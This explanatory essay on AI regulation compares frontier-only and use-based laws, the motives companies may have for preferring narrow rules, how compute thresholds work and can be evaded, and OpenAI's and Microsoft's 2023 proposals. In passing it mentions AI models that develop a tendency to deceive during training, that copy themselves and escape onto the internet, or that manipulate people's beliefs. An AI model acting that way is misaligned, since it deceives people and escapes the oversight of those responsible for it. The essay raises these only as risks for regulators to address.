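# Frontier-only and international AI regulation as the technology industry's alternative to broad AI law

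## Frontier-only rules, broad AI law and three explanations of the preference

Frontier-only regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) applies only to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and leaves other AI to existing law. Broad AI law covers AI systems of any size according to their use, for example in hiring, credit, policing or medicine. Since 2023, the leaders of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked governments for frontier-only rules. Some have also proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

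The companies say they prefer frontier-only rules because the gravest dangers come from the few strongest models. Critics suspect that they support narrow rules to prevent broader ones or to burden competitors, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The industry is also divided. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for the opposite of what the frontier companies propose. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared five large developers and found that Anthropic wants a government agency able to block a dangerous release, while Meta rejects any review before release. Any explanation of the preference therefore has to consider each company separately.

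### Scope by use and scope by model

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications, and it gives women lower scores because it was trained on the firm's past hiring. The model may be small enough to run on a laptop, but a law that applies based on how AI is used would still cover it. Colorado's governor signed such a law in May 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), it covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" in one of seven domains, including employment, and it puts duties on both the developer and the employer.

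A law can cover an AI tool without correcting its bias. The Colorado law replaced a 2024 act. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), that act had created an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law drops the duty but still gives job applicants notice and certain rights. A law's scope and its requirements are separate choices, and a company can lobby over either.

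Colorado's law would not apply if a frontier model guided someone with little training through making a biological weapon, because the law covers decisions about things such as jobs and school places. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, does address this case. Its scope depends on the model, and it applies to developers who train with an extraordinarily large amount of computing power. It covers catastrophic risks including weapon creation, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing those risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A California Assembly analysis called this approach very light-touch because it relies on transparency.

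SB 53 does not regulate the hiring tool, even if the employer replaces its small model with a frontier one. The frontier model's developer falls under the act, but the developer's duties concern mass harm, which does not include unfair ranking of applicants. A frontier-only law can therefore cover a model but not most of what people do with it. Some dangers could fall outside both frontier-only and broad AI law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a weaker model that holds non-public data on creating biological threats. Such a model could fall below any compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies) and outside any list of consequential decisions.

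In a sense, a use-based rule for weapons already exists, since building such a weapon is a crime. Perault's argument rests on this tradition of punishing the person who commits a crime with a computer rather than regulating how companies build computers. But a penalty is a weak deterrent for someone planning mass murder. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, form during training, and that users have little ability to detect or fix them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives a related reason for singling these models out: their capabilities are broad, and developers may not know all of them even after development. In a game-theoretic study by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author who described it in Fast Company Middle East, weak safety rules aimed only at the businesses that adapt a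 model can backfire.

Use-based and model-based rules both have drawbacks. Texas legislators considered a use-based bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its idea of a "decision" was very loose. Posting a vacancy on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Model-based rules depend on a proxy, such as training compute. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) of training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from that month, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, for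 instance any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. That rule would still cover much the same handful of developers.

A legislature can pass both a law on AI in hiring and a law on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act covers both in one statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour a frontier regime, say that they do not mean it to be the only way to regulate AI. A good argument for frontier rules therefore does not show why they should be the only AI rules, which is the part of the preference that most needs explaining.

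### Risk targeting, deflection and entrenchment

Risk targeting is the explanation that companies favour narrow rules because they think the gravest risks come from frontier models. It fits the older view that governments regulate to protect the public, and there is a respectable case for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments have little technical expertise, so a rule confined to those firms uses it where the risks are greatest and spares start-ups the paperwork. But risk targeting does not explain well why companies would campaign against a hiring law. Someone who worries mostly about engineered pandemics has no obvious reason to fight rules on screening job applicants, unless the rules are very badly drafted.

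Deflection is the explanation that companies favour narrow or distant rules in order to avoid broader or nearer ones. The theory comes from research on self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled polluting firms in a game with three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether a campaign for stricter law is worth the cost of organising it. If they campaign, both sides lobby and a policy emerges.
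3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever policy results.

Campaigning takes time and money, so firms can keep consumers out of politics by cutting pollution just enough. They have no reason to do this when organising is so hard that they face no threat of a campaign, and it may cost them too much when organising is very easy. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on US releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states with higher membership in conservation groups.

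AI companies differ from these polluters in offering a law as well as voluntary restraint. The logic still applies if legislators who have passed a frontier law feel that they have dealt with AI. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a related mechanism, in which companies use safety evaluations and similar practices to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company trying to deflect regulation prefers whichever rule affects its own business least at the time, which need not be a frontier rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, and some reported companies pushing for rules on individual uses instead of general-purpose models, which shifts the burden to customers.

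The entrenchment explanation is that companies favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Its classic source is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He also argued that an industry with political power will usually seek control over entry rather than cash subsidies, because new entrants would take a share of the subsidies.

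Stigler's worked example is trucking. In the early 1930s American railways faced a new competitor on short hauls, and they fought it partly through state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where rail hauls were long and trucks posed little threat to the railways. Limits were also looser where farms had many trucks and where roads were better. The link with road quality matters for the AI debate because protecting roads from damage is a good public reason for a weight limit, so the same rules reflected both private and public interests.

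Later writers call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the line about acquired regulation as the main example.

A company can gain from a rule without controlling the regulator. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* reports that an executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa said the firm had testified for mandatory climate legislation, and that the law should give credit for past progress such as Alcoa's own 22.5% cut in emissions since 1990. Similarly, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to operate at the same level.

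For AI, though, the evidence on entrenchment is mixed. Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews raised competition, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

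Writers on AI often use "capture" for both deflection and entrenchment. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This covers too little regulation as well as too much, and most of their interviewees feared weak rules or none. A company trying to deflect regulation benefits from a rule that never takes effect, whereas a company trying to entrench itself needs a rule that burdens others more than itself. Critics should therefore be careful about accusing a company of both over the same clause, because a rule with no effect keeps nobody out of the market.

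### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what a company will do when it has to commit itself. The table lists these predictions for four situations, including an offer of preemption, meaning that federal law would displace US state law.

| Situation | Risk targeting | Deflection | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding narrow bill arrives | Supports it, or seeks changes that keep its force | Praises the aim, then opposes, delays or weakens the bill | Supports it if rivals pay more to comply, and fights exemptions for them |
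| A broad bill arrives | Has little at stake; objects to bad drafting at most | Opposes it and offers a narrower or later rule | May back it if smaller firms cannot afford to comply; otherwise opposes it |
| Preemption is on offer | Accepts it only with a federal rule at least as strong on catastrophic risk | Welcomes it, above all with a weak federal rule or none | Wants one demanding national rule and gains little from a vacuum |
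| A rule would bind the company itself at a cost | Accepts the cost, but may ask that rivals bear it too | Loses enthusiasm as the cost comes near | Accepts the cost if rivals lose more, and resists if it alone pays |

Companies' behaviour is harder to interpret than the table suggests. A sincere company may oppose a narrow bill because it thinks the bill would fail. It may also insist that the rule bind its rivals, since restraint by one firm in a race achieves little, and from outside this looks just like entrenchment. Support for a very light bill is weak evidence of motive, because it requires almost no sacrifice from a sincere company, or from a deflecting one if a heavier bill is the likely alternative.

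A case is most informative when a company accepts a real burden without gaining on its rivals, or opposes a bill close to what it had requested. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* alleges the second over SB 1047, saying that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill as hard as they could. The allegation holds only to the extent that the companies that fought the bill are the ones that had asked for rules. Public statements can also mislead. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

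### Mixed motives and the merits of a rule

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, named alliances between principled and self-interested groups after bootleggers and Baptists. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalled that Baptists campaigned for laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers backed the same laws because they gained business when legal sellers closed. He had come to the idea as a government economist in the 1970s, when he found that some firms feared losing the costly regulations he hoped to remove.

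In AI, the researchers who fear catastrophe are the obvious Baptists and the companies the obvious bootleggers, but the companies employ many of those researchers, so one company may include both. For example, a developer whose leaders sincerely fear biological weapons and have paid for years of testing might back a law that makes such testing compulsory, which is risk targeting. The law would add little to the developer's own costs and much more to those of a smaller challenger, and the developer would know this. When a hiring bill came up the following year, its lobbyists might tell legislators that the state already has an AI law. All three explanations would then be true of one company, without anyone there necessarily having lied. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made a similar point, that some companies may support regulation sincerely and more self-interested actors can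 then co-opt their positions, by accident or on purpose.

A company's motives, good or bad, also do not determine whether its proposal is right. Bootleggers profit when bars close on Sundays, for example, but that does not settle whether bars should close. The economist Sam Peltzman, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), argues that rules that favour large firms may still do good on balance. His examples are requirements that drug makers prove their products safe and effective, which favour large firms over small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which drove out many small banks. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary cuts that head off a law leave both consumers and firms better off, under certain conditions, than a political fight would have. Yew and Judge, despite their suspicion, do not argue that the safety techniques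 they discuss fail to protect people.

Motive matters more when legislators decide how far to trust what a company tells them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's information advantage make AI prone to regulatory capture. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, which also have a stake in the answer. When a developer says that a test is impractical or that a threshold is the right one, a legislator usually has few independent ways to check.

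## How a compute threshold decides which developers are regulated

A legislator can check the arithmetic behind a compute threshold, provided the developer publishes two numbers about its model. The computation used in training is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the work per parameter for each token. A model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

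Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developer, Meta, trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI lists the same figure. Llama's training compute is therefore almost four times the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but well below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Meta could have crossed the California threshold by training a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens.

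Many developers keep N and D secret. An outsider can then estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, if those are known. If they aren't, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The developer knows the right number, but regulators mostly have to rely on what it reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes have no independent technical means of verifying these reports.

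### Four scope rules and three invented developers

The table compares the scope of three government rules with that of a company's proposal, the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The details of the 2023 US executive order and the EU act come mainly from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.

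| Rule | Training compute | Treatment of later training | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, since revoked | More than 10^26 | Unclear | None |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25 | Counts fine-tuning and other enhancement before release | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | None for basic duties; annual revenue above $500 million for heavier ones |
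| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | Unclear | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

A laboratory that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $10 billion a year from AI falls under all four rules, including the heavier duties in California.

A small firm has put nearly all its money into one very large model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It has $40 million in annual revenue and spends $300 million on research. The executive order and the EU act would treat it just like the rich laboratory. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low for the heavier duties to apply. Anthropic's framework exempts it entirely because it meets neither financial test, even though the framework's compute threshold is a tenth of California's.

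A software company with $800 million in revenue, of which $100 million comes from AI, adapts someone else's model. The original developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company adds 2 × 10^24 by fine-tuning. That is 1% of the original, which Heim and Koessler give as the usual proportion. How each rule treats this company depends on the wording:

- The 2023 order did not say how fine-tuning counts, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out.
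- In the EU, the Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This company uses far less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier rules up to June 2026, describes the EU's duties for fine-tuners as light.
- SB 53 adds the original training to the later changes, so the adapted model is over 10^26. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and this company has used 2% of it. It is probably outside the law. If a court read the definition the other way, the company would be a *large* frontier developer, because the revenue test counts all its revenue.
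- Anthropic's framework exempts it, because its AI revenue and research spending are both too low.

The choice of revenue figure can matter a good deal. Epoch AI's list includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Aramco trained a model with ten times that compute and fell under California's jurisdiction, SB 53 would count its oil revenue, while Anthropic's test would count only what it earned from AI or spent on AI research.

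Anthropic's exemption for small firms counts against the simplest version of the entrenchment explanation, which is that the company wants regulation to burden small challengers. The rules could still give Anthropic an advantage over rivals of its own size that have invested less in safety testing.

### How many models and developers are above each threshold

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and its table lists 12 developers, including Huawei and Mistral as well as the large American firms. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26 FLOP.

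CSIS, which also used Epoch AI's data, reported three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so only two developers were known to be over the higher threshold. The total is lower than the year before, perhaps because CSIS counted only models still on the market. Claude Opus 4 had dropped out of the top group and GPT-4.5 had joined it, although the 2025 list had put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Neither model's original training had changed, so outside estimates near a threshold deserve little confidence.

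The real number above 10^26 FLOP is probably higher than three. Epoch AI put the largest known training run in mid-2026 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, and found that frontier training compute had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Google and Anthropic are unlikely to have stayed below 10^26 throughout. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but the statute applies to the compute a developer actually used, whether or not outsiders can estimate it.

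Developers may also have made fewer very large training runs than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. That gives companies a reason to use their computing power in other ways.

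The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that the number of models will rise to 165 above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A rule that at first covers a handful of companies can therefore become fairly broad without being amended.

At the opposite extreme, the 2023 order set a threshold that, by Epoch AI's estimates, no released model exceeded while the order was in force. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the first model estimated to be over 10^26, Grok-3, came out the following month. Companies that welcomed the order in 2023 were therefore supporting a rule that covered none of the models then on sale, although it did require them to notify the government of planned runs above the threshold.

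### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with stronger capabilities, and stronger capabilities with a greater potential for harm. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They defend the measure mostly on practical grounds.

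A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because runs that cost millions of dollars are planned in advance. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft during training, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer can evade the threshold by training less, but this makes the model weaker and presumably less dangerous. Meta, for example, could have kept Llama 3.1 405B under 10^25 by stopping at about 4 trillion tokens.

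A compute threshold also spares small firms, because training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing power for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 FLOP about $7 million, excluding staff and experiments. Few start-ups or university groups spend that much on one model. This protection weakens over time, though, since the computing power that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years.

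Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as an initial filter. They argue that a developer who crosses it should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and that the results should determine most of the safeguards. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with 45 million monthly users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should be scrutinized and what regulators can measure.

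Heim and Koessler also say that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. They favour addressing discrimination through rules on how AI is used, and copyright and privacy through rules on general-purpose models of every size. A company that cited their paper against a law on AI in hiring would be omitting this part of their argument.

### Where compute and danger come apart

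Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the thresholds adopted so far are shortsighted and likely to fail. She objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and the memorisation of private data, tend to increase with model size but already appear in models far below either threshold.

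Her main evidence is that small models keep outperforming larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. These comparisons are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameters, while the regulatory thresholds are set in FLOP. By the 6ND formula, a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Her broader point still holds, because better data and training methods do get more capability out of each operation.

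Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a developer with no model on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and Cohere based a policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. In the paper, Cohere asked for adjustable thresholds and clearer rules on counting FLOP, and warned that a focus on compute could draw safety staff away from present harms. There is little apparent self-interest in this position, since Cohere was probably outside the existing thresholds and some of the alternatives might have covered it.

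Heim and Koessler replied that her essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Both sides accept that compute predicts risk badly, but they disagree over whether it is still good enough to decide who gets a closer look. It is good enough as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold, and most of the newer objections concern those models.

#### Computation spent when a model is used

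A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing among them. Neither method adds to training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put them below even the EU's threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging approach and finds that none of them addresses computation during use. The paper suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that compensates with more computation during use.

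That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, and the method has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that returns level off, so running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computation could waste most of it. But the same paper identifies a serious problem for training thresholds, with no easy fix. If the law also counted computation during use, a model's status would depend on how much computation each customer used, which the developer cannot know in advance. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, though not sufficient regulation by themselves.

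#### Distillation

Distillation is the training of a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Much of the computation behind the new model's abilities then counts toward the stronger model's total, and little counts toward its own. An early version of New York's frontier bill, the RAISE Act, tried to address this with a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators later removed that tier. CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made with other techniques.

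#### Narrow biological models

Some of the models most relevant to biological weapons are small by frontier standards. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. SB 53 would exclude ESM3 because it was trained with too little compute, and perhaps also because the act covers only models designed for general use. Anthropic's framework would also exclude it, although biological weapons are first on Anthropic's list of risks. The 2023 order handled this better, with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

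Article 51(1)(b) of the EU act allows the European Commission to place a model below the 10^25 compute threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 this way. ESM3 would first have to count as a general-purpose model, which is not obvious because it works on proteins. The power also helps only if officials know about the model and are willing to act.

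### Revising the threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms and chips improve. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as chips get cheaper and training runs grow, the threshold also covers more models that are well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run in two years will use 25 times as much compute as the largest today.

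*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. By the median forecast, that change would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81, though *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a wide range of 103 to 306 for the current threshold. Article 51(3) of the EU act already allows the threshold to be revised but contains no formula for doing so. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, in a study for the Commission's research service (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). Anthropic wants a US agency to review its criteria at least once a year.

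Hooker would adjust the threshold automatically by setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a percentile only ranks models against one another, so the rule would exempt most leading models even if all of them were dangerous, and cover some even if none were. Having officials review the threshold avoids this problem, but each review gives companies a new chance to lobby over who is covered, using figures that often only they have.

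### Testing capabilities or measuring the company

Another answer is to regulate models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts as the field advances and would include a small model that reasons very well. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, complains that thresholds based on compute alone depart from the AI Act's technologically neutral design. A capability test would address much of that complaint.

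If a rule applies only to models with certain capabilities, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. Requiring every developer to test would burden the small firms that thresholds are meant to spare, so a cheaper measure must decide who tests. Heim and Koessler add that a developer might adjust its score on a benchmark to stay outside the rule. A capability trigger therefore works better as a second stage after a compute filter than as a replacement for one. Anthropic says that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, but it does not propose one yet.

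The third approach is to measure the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research, which would include OpenAI however small its next model was. Anthropic's framework uses the same sum in one of its two financial tests but also keeps a compute threshold. It would require a covered developer's risk reports to include every model the developer offers to outsiders, so small models from large companies would not escape regulation entirely.

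According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668, which had not passed by mid-2026, would apply when a developer has spent both more than $5 million in compute on a model and more than $100 million on developing models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, because the annual total would include the many experiments that precede a cheap final run.

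Tests based on company size miss dangerous models from firms without much revenue or a large research budget, such as the small firm with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing power for that firm's final run would have cost about $105 million. If chips keep improving at the same rate, it will cost about half that by late 2026 and a quarter by late 2028. At any of those prices, the firm would remain exempt under Anthropic's present criteria until it grew or the agency's annual review changed the rule.

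## OpenAI's 2023 call for a licence and an agency

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a compute threshold to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. A US executive order set such a threshold for frontier AI that October. The other witnesses at the hearing were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

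Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. Safety standards would set tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass them before release.
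3. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Altman was less definite about who would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest definition, but the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents.

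Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and "not for what these models are capable of today". OpenAI could therefore have gone on selling GPT-4, then its best model, without a licence. Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so the proposal would not have affected the company immediately. But by the time Congress had passed a law and staffed an agency, OpenAI would probably have been among the first companies to need a licence.

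Altman's proposal was softer in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a much lighter burden than licensing, because a developer that registers only has to tell the government about a model, while one that needs a licence has to wait for approval. In written replies to senators that June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), he limited the idea to "future generations" of models, likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". If every model already on the market counts as shown to be safe, the threshold rises with each release and the requirement applies only to models that have not yet been released.

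Altman also agreed to several rules unrelated to frontier models. He liked the idea of independent scorecards for the accuracy of existing models, supported labels on AI-generated images and said a national privacy law would be good. This does not look like deflection, though no bill was under discussion and a witness risks little by agreeing with a senator.

### The essay on superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that such systems might pose an existential risk, so governments could not simply wait and react. They made three proposals.

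OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments might set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, or everyone might agree to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Either step would have been drastic. A cap would hold back whoever was in front and let the others catch up. OpenAI was arguably in front in May 2023, so it is hard to see this part of the proposal as a bid for advantage. But OpenAI did not say how anyone would measure a year's growth in capability, or who would enforce the limit.

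They also expected the world to need something like the IAEA. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use might make this feasible. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They did not explain in the essay what would happen to a country that refused inspection.

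OpenAI's last proposal was technical work on making a superintelligence safe, which it called an open research question. This was also a problem for the proposed agency, which would be testing systems against standards that nobody yet knew how to write.

Under the heading "What's not in scope", OpenAI said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which it described as burdensome. It argued that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies" and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. It also argued that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would weaken the focus on the systems that worried it.

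The second reason is a fair statement of risk targeting, and it resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's later argument about scarce government expertise. The first is much weaker. It compares AI with the internet without offering evidence, and senators at the hearing had treated the internet as a warning. Durbin recalled that the government had given online platforms breathing space, and he listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the results. He saw a resemblance between AI and social media as a reason to regulate AI early.

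The essay also seems at odds with what Altman had said about audits. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about independent testing of the models then in use, Altman called such audits very important. Six days later, he and his co-authors listed audits among the burdens that weaker models should not face. He may have meant voluntary audits when he answered Blumenthal, but a senator could easily have missed that.

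The exemption is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. It frees weaker models only from "the kind of regulation we describe here", and the essay says that today's risks need mitigating too. It does not argue against a law on AI in hiring, for example. OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act is clearer evidence of its attitude to broad law.

### Microsoft's licence for data centres

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published its own plan, *Governing AI*, on 25 May 2023, with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith (Smith, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft thought existing law was probably best for most AI applications but wanted a new agency for powerful foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The agency would license highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them.

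The second licence would give the regulator another place to check. A developer might understate what its model can do, but it still needs a very large number of chips, often in a building that another company owns. Microsoft also wanted "know your customer" duties, similar to the checks that banks make against fraud. Because the licence would extend to data centres that run models, it might also help with computation used when models run, which a training threshold does not count.

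Microsoft operates many such data centres, so it was volunteering its own business for regulation. The same rule would apply to its large cloud rivals and to smaller providers, which have less revenue to pay for compliance. Microsoft's support would therefore be expected whether the aim was to target risk or to entrench large companies, and the blueprint alone is not enough to tell which.

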